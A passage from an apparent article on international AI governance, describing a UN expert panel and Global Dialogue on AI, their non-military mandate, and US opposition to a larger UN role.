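The United Nations offers a wider but even weaker forum. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not for their governments, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so the understanding from Shenzhen is outside their mandate.

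Boudreaux and colleagues see disagreement about risk as an obstacle to a treaty. An independent panel could help with this, and governments may trust its findings more than those of a rival's safety institute. But the panel cannot require any government or company to give it information. The United States has also been hostile to a larger UN role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.
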